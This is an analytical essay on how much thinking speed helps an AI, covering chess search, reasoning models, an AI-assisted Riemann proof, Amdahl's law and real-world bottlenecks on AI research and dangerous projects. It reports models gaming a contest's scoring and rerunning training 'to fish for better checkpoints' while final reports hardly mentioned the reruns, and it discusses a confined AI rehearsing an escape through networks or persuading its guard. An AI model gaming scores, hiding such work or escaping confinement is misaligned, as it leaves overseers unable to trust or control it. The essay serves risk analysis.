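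Current AI models build on their own results to some extent. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC, a set of puzzles that a model solves through a series of actions. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed its older actions too. When testers kept the model's reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the model's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much.

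Learning from experience seems to be harder. The research group Epoch AI uses a complex board game to test whether models improve at a task by attempting it repeatedly, and the group's *Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that they struggled. In the October *Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported that within six months the best models had gone from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of runs at its basic difficulty. Companies released new models during those months, so this doesn't show that any one model learned from its own games. An AGI that improved only when its makers trained a new version would gain much less from a thousand subjective years than a person would.

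### What speed is relative to

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagined a society of simulated people in a simulated world. If faster computers sped up the people and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants would notice nothing, because their clocks, conversations and weather would keep the same pace relative to one another. If they could see the real world, it would appear to slow down, and the people in it would look slower "but not dumber".

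Speed therefore matters only in relation to something slower. Hutter considered what happens to an agent when its speed changes relative to its surroundings.

| What speeds up | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Agent and surroundings equally | No change in how they interact |
| Agent only | More thought behind each decision, but less new information for each hour of thinking |
| Surroundings only | More information for each decision, but less thought |

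A detective who thinks a thousand times faster still has the same clues. She may notice a contradiction she would have missed before, but eventually she needs new clues. Hutter suspected that anyone can do only so much with a fixed amount of information, though he thought this less clear than the limit on how much information a slow thinker can use.

He also questioned whether a faster program is more intelligent than a slower one that gives the same answers. With Shane Legg, he had proposed a measure of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

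Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment such as a game or a job, and *V* is the agent's expected success in it. *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all environments and gives simpler ones more weight. The formula has no term for clock time, so a program that takes a year over each chess move scores the same as one that finds the same moves in a second. The test of results includes a deadline because real opponents don't wait a year for a move.

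The measure has a maximum. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, perfect players could differ only in speed. Chess also has a best way to play, though nobody could build a computer big enough to find it by searching every line to the end. Hutter pointed out that if people were already close to the maximum in general, they could record a fast society, play the recording in slow motion and understand it. He doubted that they were close, because "humans are not faster but more intelligent than dogs" and he saw no good reason to put people near the top of the scale.

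The recording gives people a practical way to tell the two kinds of advantage apart. If they can follow an AGI's work once they have time to study it, its advantage was speed. But they might still be too late. Hutter expected human observers to fall increasingly far behind the recordings, and he noted that split seconds decide many winner-take-all sporting contests.

### When faster machines design better ones

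In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers likewise treats speed and intelligence as independent, so that making a machine faster doesn't by itself make it more intelligent. He distinguishes a speed explosion, in which fast machines design still faster ones, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines design more intelligent ones, and either could happen without the other.

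Chalmers also shows how gains in speed and intelligence might combine. Suppose a machine needs two subjective years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The first design takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and so on. The total stays under four years however many generations there are. After ten generations, the machines would be about 1,000 times faster than the first but only 2.6 times as intelligent, on whatever scale makes such a comparison meaningful. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, but Chalmers thinks human brains are probably nowhere near them.

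This depends on each generation of machines improving on the last by the same percentage. Chalmers mentions that the gains might halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on. In that case the machines would never be more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the first. Thinking faster would get them to that limit sooner but would not raise it.

Speed might still lead indirectly to more intelligent minds. Chalmers doubts that people could make a more intelligent mind just by copying brains more accurately, since a perfect copy would be only as intelligent as the original. But he thinks brain copies running on fast hardware might find another way to build a more intelligent machine much sooner than people would. His argument is close to Bostrom's claim about indirect reach, and it doesn't establish how difficult the design work would be.

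### Chess and thinking time

Chess offers a relatively clean measure of the effect of thinking time, because a program's thinking time can change while its knowledge stays the same. In 1982 Ken Thompson published an experiment in which versions of his chess program Belle played one another. The versions differed in how many half-moves (turns by one player) they looked ahead. A version that looked four half-moves ahead had a rating of about 1,200, a beginner's level, while one that looked nine ahead had a rating of about 2,300, a master's level.

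The second version had the same knowledge of chess as the first and had only examined more positions, but anyone who saw only the moves would probably have said that it understood chess better. To this extent, extra thinking produced what looked like a new ability.

The gains shrank, though, from more than 300 rating points for the first extra half-move to about 120 for the last. Each extra half-move also makes the search take about six times as long. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, but a good program can skip enough of them to reduce the factor from 35 to roughly √35. A program that became a million times faster could therefore look about eight half-moves further ahead, or four moves for each player.

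Chess also suits a fast thinker unusually well. Unlike the detective, who is short of clues, a chess player can get everything they need to know from the board and the rules.

### Longer reasoning in language models

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Before then, most language models answered at once or after a short explanation. OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American school students. Its earlier model, GPT-4o, solved 12 percent of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74 percent at the first attempt. Each time OpenAI multiplied o1's thinking time by the same factor, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount, so each further gain took more additional thinking time than the last.

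In a later experiment, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025, *s1*) kept a model reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This raised its accuracy on the same exam from 50 to 57 percent. Extending the reasoning further did not help, and the model sometimes got stuck in repetitive loops. This resembles Vinge's repeating tape loop, though he expected that only after a few thousand years.

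More thinking doesn't always make up for a weaker mind. Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort produces about 29 times as much text per reply as Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort, assuming that writing takes up most of each model's response time, yet it scores lower for ability on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The two models are much closer in ability than a dog and a person, so the comparison supports only a mild form of Vinge's point.

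### One long attempt or many short ones

A model can use extra time to think for longer or to make new attempts, and OpenAI tried both with o1. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its score on the mathematics exam from 74 to 83 percent, and using a second program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93 percent. Many of the extra attempts were useful only because there was a way to pick out the right answer.

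Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) studied this more directly in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave a model up to 250 attempts to repair each real software fault and used automatic tests to identify successful repairs. The model fixed 15.9 percent of the faults with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. On problems without automatic tests, choosing the most common answer stopped helping after several hundred attempts, and correct answers the model had produced often went unidentified.

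The arithmetic of repeated attempts is simple. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 250 attempts give a 92 percent chance of at least one success. If the chance is one in a million, a million attempts give a 63 percent chance. If the chance is zero, more attempts don't help. This may be why speeding up Vinge's dog seems hopeless, while speeding up a mathematician doesn't. The mathematician might have one good idea in a million, and thinking faster could produce it much sooner.

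Making many independent attempts doesn't require a fast thinker, because a million ordinary mathematicians could make one each. A fast thinker's advantage is that it can learn from one attempt before making the next, so *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, rises as it goes. If the first hundred approaches all fail for the same reason, it can look for one that avoids that problem, but only if it finds out that they failed.

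### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it together with the company's AI, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts Alpöge's timeline, which starts on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general version.

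Speed explains the size of the proof. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At 300 words a page, a typist who did nothing else would need about 12 years to copy them out, so no single person could have written them in six weeks. But Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument a great deal, so its length may be a poor measure of how much thinking it needed.

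Speed explains less about why anyone found a proof at all. Suppose Claude reasoned 25 times faster than a person, which is about the middle of the range for leading models. In the 41 days of Alpöge's timeline, one copy working around the clock would have done about 12 years of full-time human thinking. Some mathematicians have spent longer than that on the problem, and the profession as a whole had 167 years to solve it. Many copies working at once could have done far more, but Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge didn't disclose how much computing power he used.

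Breadth of knowledge probably helped. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which is more than most specialists have mastered. Mathematicians before the 1970s therefore lacked many of the results it uses, so people had a fair chance at the problem for less than the full 167 years.

Alpöge also contributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he had been interested in the problem since he was a student. He had seen two quite different ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. He said Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes contrasted these months of expert guidance with 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in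 October, most of which came from a single prompt.

One of Claude's suggestions especially amazed Alpöge. The proof is based on an argument from a related setting that uses multiplicity, roughly the number of times an equation has the same solution. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude were considering a chain of operations called theta lifts as a substitute, and Claude proposed that for a sum of length *X* the chain should have length √*X*, or a thousand operations for a sum of a million terms.

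The suggestion is only one line long, so fast writing doesn't explain its value. We can't tell from the finished proof whether Claude found it immediately or after rejecting a thousand worse ideas. If Claude found it immediately, it had something like Vinge's better thinking, at least on this point, but if it had to search, a slower mathematician might have found the same idea with enough patience.

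The day after the announcement, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematical library certified that the code proves the hypothesis. Torres explains that they had to check that the formal statement matched the informal one, that the code ran and proved the statement, and that it didn't exploit a fault in Lean itself. Just reading the 250,000 pages at 240 words a minute would take a person more than two and a half years of full-time work. People could therefore confirm the result long before they understood it, and Claude could find out which steps worked without waiting for a human referee.

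### A training method that models failed to match

A test by Epoch AI in October 2026 had a less impressive result. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about this method or could use the internet.

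GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics chip time, equal to running one chip for 125 days. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent after Epoch AI adjusted for that. Sol also seemed to have borrowed from older methods it knew about. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

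Both models could write experiments and analyse the results much faster than a person, but this speed didn't lead either of them to a good idea. Scoring was part of the problem. Training results vary by chance, and both models repeated nearly identical training runs several times, which gave useless changes more chances to look helpful. If the random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the true value on average. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. The final reports hardly mentioned the reruns, so people had to check all the work themselves.

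Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra built its method from a partial copy of the human one and got the highest score. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the human method but gave up after several bad results. Since these models already knew the idea and still fell short, Owen and Bye concluded that both having ideas and carrying them out were difficult for the models.

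Another experiment suggests that the failure wasn't a general inability to improve AI training. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small network to recognise pictures with 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. The paper reports that Fable set a new record, but also reports specification gaming, which means satisfying the scoring rules without doing what their designer wanted. A model with enough time to look for loopholes can exploit even a simple score.

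AI companies report greater progress in their own research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol post-trained Luna from a fairly vague instruction, and Anthropic says humans make less than 10% of its decisions about research direction. But the companies were describing their own systems, and improving a smaller model with known methods is easier than inventing a method. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that models' AI research abilities were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Epoch AI's result, which comes from a test of one research problem, could therefore soon be out of date.

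### Tasks with cheap checks

The models have done better on tasks where mistakes can be detected quickly. A program such as Lean can reject a faulty proof, and it is easy to tell when a game of *Slay the Spire* has been lost. Mantell and Stewart also describe a test in which six models tried 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No program can determine whether an article is worth publishing, and the models couldn't yet replace the staff.

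More attempts in parallel don't necessarily solve this problem. In CRUX, a Princeton project that MINT Research also describes, agents wrote papers on research questions that human authors had studied, and those authors rejected the papers. The agents handled the engineering but struggled with other parts of the research. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) describes the model's "ultra mode" as delegating work. When the CRUX test was repeated with this mode, the agents failed in the same ways.

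In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Epoch AI's result is a reason to doubt, for now, that making better AI can be tested that way, because a noisy score isn't a definite test. But researchers can reduce the noise by paying for larger experiments.

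For work that can be checked easily and reliably, a large enough speed-up could count as a new ability if abilities are judged by results. An AGI with an *s* of 10,000 would do about 190 years of thinking in a week, more than the time between Riemann's conjecture and its proof. If it were as good as a capable mathematician and could keep building on its results, no number of human mathematicians could do the same serial work in that week, even if a person could have had each of its ideas. Today's models have a far smaller *s*, and the Riemann proof doesn't show that speed made the difference.

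Some dangerous work is also easy to check. An attacker who finds a flaw in a program can test it on a private copy as often as necessary, and Epoch AI reported signs in July that AI was already finding such flaws at scale. Vinge's captive could prepare an escape through a computer network the same way if it had a copy of the software confining it. Talking a guard into opening the door is harder to rehearse, because the captive could spend a subjective century on the speech and still not know whether it would work on that particular guard.

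## How far experiments, machines and institutions limit a fast thinker

Most work requires something from outside the thinker, such as a test result, a spare part or a signature, and thinking faster doesn't make these arrive sooner. If waiting for them takes up enough of the total time, even a very fast AGI might finish only a little sooner than a person would.

### Waiting for experiments

Pinker put this argument to Deutsch in the dialogue that Walker hosted. He said nobody can deduce everything about the world from first principles, so people have to go and look, "at a rate that will be limited by the world". His example was the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers give a treatment to patients chosen by chance and compare them with patients who didn't get it. The researchers have to wait five years to learn whether a drug keeps people alive that long.

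Deutsch agreed. He said that people who expect runaway improvement imagine an AI improving its own hardware, but that doing so requires scientific experiments, which take time "no matter how fast it thinks". He considered runaway improvement one of the least plausible parts of scenarios in which AI destroys humanity.

His reply suits hardware better than software, because an AI that rewrites its own program can test the new version on computers it already has. Pinker's example also concerns knowledge that nobody has yet, but a fast thinker could do a great deal, good or bad, with what people have already discovered and written down.

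### What waiting does to a speed-up

Amdahl's law shows how much waiting matters. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a job when a person does it, and a machine does that part *s* times faster, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Take a project of 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and ten of waiting for a laboratory. When *s* is 100, the thinking takes 0.9 days and the waiting still takes ten, so the project goes about nine times faster. When *s* is 1,000,000, the thinking takes eight seconds, but the project still takes ten days.

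| Share of the job that is thinking, *p* | Whole job when *s* = 10 | When *s* = 100 | When *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times faster | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 91 | 999 |

If half of a job is waiting, a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person finishes it only slightly sooner than one that thinks ten times faster. Whether *s* is 100 or a million therefore matters only for jobs that are almost entirely thought, and even these are limited by small amounts of waiting. A person would hardly notice spending one day in a hundred waiting, but that wait limits the speed-up to 100, however fast the machine thinks.

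In the formula, the project's plan is fixed. A fast thinker might find a plan that requires less waiting, and much of the disagreement is about how often it could do this.

### Physical limits on acting quickly

Readers of Critch's argument also pointed out that a machine needs more energy to move faster. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed. Suppose a five-kilogram robot arm takes a second to reach one metre a second, which requires 2.5 joules. To make the same movement in a hundredth of the time, it has to reach 100 metres a second, which requires 25,000 joules. The motor has to supply that energy in a hundredth of a second, so the power rises a million times, to 2.5 megawatts, about what a wind turbine produces in a good wind. At a million times the original speed, the arm would move at about 90 times the speed a rocket needs to escape the Earth's gravity.

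An AGI's body would therefore be much slower than its mind. Small machines can move faster because they have less mass and less far to move. A housefly, for example, beats its wings about 200 times a second. But faster thinking doesn't make living cells grow faster, and even fast-growing bacteria take about 20 minutes to divide. A mind with an *s* of 1,000,000 would do 38 years of thinking in that time. A message to the far side of the world takes at least 67 milliseconds, or more than 18 hours of thinking at that speed, so the AGI couldn't spread one train of thought across continents without long delays.

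These delays hinder the thinker much less at lower speeds. When *s* is 100, the bacteria take about 33 subjective hours to divide and the message takes about seven subjective seconds.

### Tools and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument from laboratories to whole societies. They think people who fear superintelligence should worry instead about power, the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people have gained power through technology and knowledge while their bodies and brains stayed much the same, as Grace's comparison of Alice and Bob also suggests.

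Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and people's slow adoption of those products. Even if a method improves overnight, a factory or hospital needs longer to reorganise. Electricity did not raise productivity much until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. They could learn how to do this only by trying.

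Learning by trial and error is also slower when errors hurt people. The program AlphaZero learned chess in only a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because engineers couldn't safely put many more cars on the road until the existing ones drove well enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit to apply to new drugs and economic policies, since societies won't allow unlimited experiments on people.

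One of their examples is less clearly about waiting. The company Epic sold hospitals a program for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which gave away the answer in the tests but didn't help diagnose sepsis early. Engineers with more time to think might have noticed that flaw without seeing a patient, though they would have found it much harder to predict how busy doctors would respond to the false alarms.

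Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are slow, but think this doesn't matter for most work because few jobs require rapid reactions or long chains of calculation. For jobs that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools to handle the fast parts. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, a captive AI with the equivalent of a century to prepare its case might be only slightly more likely than a good con artist to persuade its guard to release it.

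*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, says these two predictions are already wrong or soon will be. It also argues that technology itself came from intelligence. Powerful people often aren't the cleverest, but they can hire physicists, so intelligence may be necessary for power even if it isn't enough. This is a fair objection to treating technology as a separate source of power. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest on the delay between having an idea and building something with it, which this objection doesn't remove.

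The reply is also right that slow adoption is evidence more about institutions than about the technology. A company has to persuade customers, train staff and satisfy regulators, but an attacker doesn't. A criminal can break into a hospital's computers without changing how the hospital works.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar distinction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They say slow adoption supports their view of AI's effect on jobs, while their view of misuse depends on resilience, which means spreading defences across society instead of relying on one chokepoint. The fact that factories took 40 years to benefit from electricity is therefore a poor reason to expect a fast attacker to be slow.

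Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect society to be held back more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI improves. But they expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they think work should start with the bottlenecks. For example, some people predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and others answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether the trials could be faster, perhaps with more testing on computers or different regulators.

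Institutions are a less dependable limit on a fast-thinking AI than biological processes such as bacterial division, because governments can change how long institutions take. A government can shorten a drug approval process, and the more good drugs an AI proposes, the more reason it will have to do so.

### Getting more from each experiment

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much more a project achieves when it gets more intelligence and everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei listed several things that could limit AI in the same way, including scarce data, slow experiments, and people's reluctance to change their laws and habits. He expected these to hold AI back a great deal at first and less later, as it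 found ways around them.

Amodei estimated that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, roughly ten times the usual pace. He imagined millions of AIs working at 10 to 100 times human speed, so he was allowing for a lot of waiting. If the tenfold gain came entirely from thinking 100 times faster (*s* = 100), thinking would have to make up 91 percent of biological research, which seems high for a subject that depends so much on laboratories. Kapoor and colleagues cite his prediction of a compressed century as typical of people who expect superintelligence to remove bottlenecks. That is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay discusses bottlenecks at length.

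If thinking made up less of the work, the AIs would have to reduce the waiting to get a tenfold gain, and a better plan can sometimes do that. Suppose one of 1,000 parts is faulty, and a day-long test can show whether any chosen group contains it. Testing one part at a time would take about 500 days on average, while testing half the parts, then half of whichever group contains the fault, and so on, would take ten. With ten sets of equipment, all ten tests could run on the same day if each part were assigned to a different combination of test groups.

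That trick reduces 500 days of testing to one, but the test itself cannot take less than a day. The trick also requires copies of each part, or tests that can share a copy. A person could have thought of it too, though a fast thinker would have more time to look for such shortcuts before each experiment.

A computer model can sometimes replace an experiment. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of predicting a protein's shape, where accuracy had been stuck at about 40 percent until Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. Predicting a shape takes far less time than measuring it in a laboratory. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so an AGI couldn't have built it by thought alone if nobody had made those measurements.

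Computer tests can also mislead. OpenAI warns in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that such tests are often of limited value for AI models of proteins, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

Another way to save time is to let AI direct the laboratory. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a project in which GPT-5 improved a process for making proteins outside living cells. All the results came from one protein, and when the researchers tried 12 others, a common detection method found only six of them. The robots may have shortened the work, but people still had to handle the chemicals and help improve the procedures.

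Research is also only one source of economic growth. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* attributes about 10 percent of productivity growth to private research and about half to capital deepening (giving each worker more equipment). An AGI that only produced ideas would speed up the smaller of these. This matters for whether fast thinking will make the world rich, but less for whether it is dangerous, because a weapon can do harm without raising productivity.

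### Waiting for chips

AI research needs experiments, but researchers can run them on computers, without recruiting patients or growing cells, so *p* may be large in this field. Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* considers what would happen if AI systems took over the research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would make these systems more capable or let more of them run on the same chips, and they would then improve the software further.

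Whether this process speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas run out. In a simple model, software improves by a fixed factor each time the total research effort so far doubles, and the AIs work at a rate proportional to the software's quality. Progress accelerates if the factor is above two and slows down if it is below two. With a factor of 2.3, each doubling of effort takes 13 percent less time than the one before, while with a factor of 1.7 it takes 18 percent longer. Forethought concludes that software has probably been improving fast enough for progress to accelerate, so the first AIs able to do all AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months.

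Forethought also examines two bottlenecks. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI could take months. It expects both to slow progress without necessarily preventing the explosion. If training took three months, a company could produce at most four generations a year, and researchers with an *s* of 100 would have 25 subjective years between one generation and the next. They could spend that time on theory, or on improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch, but they might run out of useful things to do.

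*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post written mostly by Ryan Greenblatt, adds a third, much worse company to the two with 4,000 and 200,000 staff. All three have the same total computing power, equal to ten million H100 chips running for a year, but very different amounts of time to use it.

| Company | Subjective time | Staff | Ability of staff | Chips running at once |
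|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody above the current median | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | The current mix | 10 million |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | All among the best | 200,000 |

Greenblatt expects SlowCorp to do badly, and guesses that NormalCorp could match its entire output in a tenth of NormalCorp's time or less. He points out that AutomatedCorp has about the same advantage over NormalCorp as NormalCorp has over SlowCorp, so it should be at least ten times faster again. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, which has only five times as many as SlowCorp, but Greenblatt counts each increase as a roughly threefold gain because it is hard to use so many people well. Anyone who thinks that slower researchers would be a disaster but faster ones would hardly help has to explain why extra speed stops being useful at just the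 speed of today's companies.

One explanation is that companies have already balanced their staff against their chips. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would produce far less, but one with a hundred times as much would produce little more without extra land. He doubts this applies to AI research, because computing power grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and researchers kept finding uses for it.

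A reader of the *Slow corporations* post replied that progress might depend on the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models, rather than on total computing power. The largest models grew along with the supply of chips, so that number didn't rise much. The growth in computing power therefore doesn't show whether a shortage of such experiments was holding progress back. Noisy results, like those in Epoch AI's October test, make any such shortage worse, because researchers need more runs to tell an improvement from luck.

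Under Amdahl's law, even infinitely fast researchers couldn't reach Greenblatt's best guess of a 20-fold speed-up if more than 5 percent of the present work were waiting that nobody could shorten. Greenblatt also asks readers to ignore the difficulty of fitting a long training run into a short time, which is one of the two bottlenecks that concern Forethought. His comparison is a good argument against assuming that faster AI researchers would be useless, but it doesn't show how much they would speed up the work.

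### Protein designs in the laboratory

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes work that offers some evidence for both sides of this argument. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many drugs are proteins that stick to a target in the body. GPT-6 models, which weren't built specifically for biology, proposed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. OpenAI then had to test the proteins in a laboratory to see whether they worked.

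凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to fit five targets, while specialised models supplied the amino acids and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) showed signs of binding to their targets, including at least one for each target. RFdiffusion, a specialised program, had a 19 percent success rate in its original paper, but the two weren't tested against each other.

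In a second experiment, the models started from proteins that already worked. They redesigned the parts of six nanobodies (small antibodies) that attach to their targets, and 128 of the 182 redesigned versions (70 percent) bound. Of 272 fragments based on five antibodies used as treatments, 179 (66 percent) still bound.

Better designs reduce the number of tests needed. If each design has a 10.9 percent chance of working, a researcher needs about 26 of them for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At 70 percent, three are enough. But a laboratory can test 26 designs side by side. If making and testing a batch takes three weeks, it takes three weeks for either 3 or 26 designs, so the better designs might save money without saving much time.

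Suppose a project takes a team five months of design and one month of laboratory work. An AI that designed instantly would cut the project to one month, making it six times faster. After that, only faster laboratory work could shorten it further. An AGI with an *s* of 100 would have more than eight subjective years to think during that month and could prepare designs for every result it thought likely, but it would still have to wait for the actual result.

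OpenAI's newest internal model has designed proteins that still await laboratory tests, according to 凤凰网. On MotifBench, a test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7 percent of these designs met the standard, against 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion. Even a protein that binds perfectly is a long way from being a drug, because showing that it is safe and helps patients requires the kind of trial Pinker described.

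### Which dangerous projects would have to wait

The same reasoning applies to projects meant to cause harm. The judgements of *p* below are rough because nobody has measured it for most of these projects, but the differences between projects are large.

| Project | What the thinker waits for | Share that is thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in software | Test runs on a private copy | Large |
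| Planning a fraud or forging records | Very little until someone has to respond | Large |
| Improving AI software | Chips and training runs | Disputed |
| Deceiving or recruiting people | Their replies and decisions | Small to moderate |
| Making a biological or chemical weapon | Materials and laboratory work | Small for an expert |
| Building robots, factories or an army | Materials, construction and transport | Small |
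| Gaining legal or political power | Courts, elections and other people's consent | Small |

A high *s* could make an enormous difference to projects with a large *p*. An AGI might have a working attack on a widely used program before the program's maintainers finished a meeting. On the physical projects, it would have to work at closer to the pace of a well-run company, and on the last group, at the pace of everyone else involved.

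How much time a fast adviser saves also depends on whom it advises. An expert who wanted to make a weapon might spend nearly all the time in a laboratory, so the adviser would save little. Someone without the expert's training might spend years learning what to do, so *p* could be large. The adviser still couldn't supply the materials or do the laboratory work, but it could remove much of the delay that now keeps most people from getting that far.

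An AGI could also avoid some of the waiting by using things people have already built. Constructing a factory takes years, but breaking into the computers that control an existing one is a software project with a large *p*. The same is true of power stations, bank accounts and delivery robots. How long the physical world would delay an AGI therefore depends partly on how much of it people have connected to computers the AGI could reach.

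## Whether people using fast AI tools can keep pace with a fast AI agent

People facing a fast AGI would have fast AI of their own. Grace argues that "human-level" ability therefore changes as tools improve, and that an AI agent should be compared with a person using the best tools of the day. An agent that made pictures would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022, who could use an image generator. If people always get a tool version of each new ability, agents may never gain an overwhelming lead. Deutsch argues that people could speed up their own thinking, but Grace's argument requires no change to the brain because a machine does the fast work.

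Grace lists three advantages an agent might still have. There might be no equivalent tool, for example if training a capable system always produced an agent. An agent can also adjust every step to suit the final goal, while a tool that does one part of a job does it without being adjusted to the rest. And using a tool takes effort, so someone who can multiply in their head will do it more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

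She thinks the effort of using a tool matters most in brief, fast, unimportant tasks. Being good at mental arithmetic might help someone buy cheaper groceries, but it won't help much with a large financial decision, because anyone would use a calculator for that. She imagines a future in which agents handle fast-changing situations much better, while tools do most of the large, one-off jobs such as advanced science.

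But a large job can consist of thousands of short tasks. If consulting a tool takes ten seconds of a person's time, consulting it 10,000 times takes about 28 hours. How far a person with tools falls behind therefore depends more on how often the work needs the person's input than on how important the job is.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about ten bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

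One of their examples is an expert typist, who copies 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister told The Transmitter that this means the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

Slow fingers don't seem to be the cause, because people are also slow at taking in information. One record holder at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at about 12 bits a second. A champion at memorising the order of a pack of cards managed about 18 bits a second, and a champion at memorising a long string of ones and zeros managed about five.

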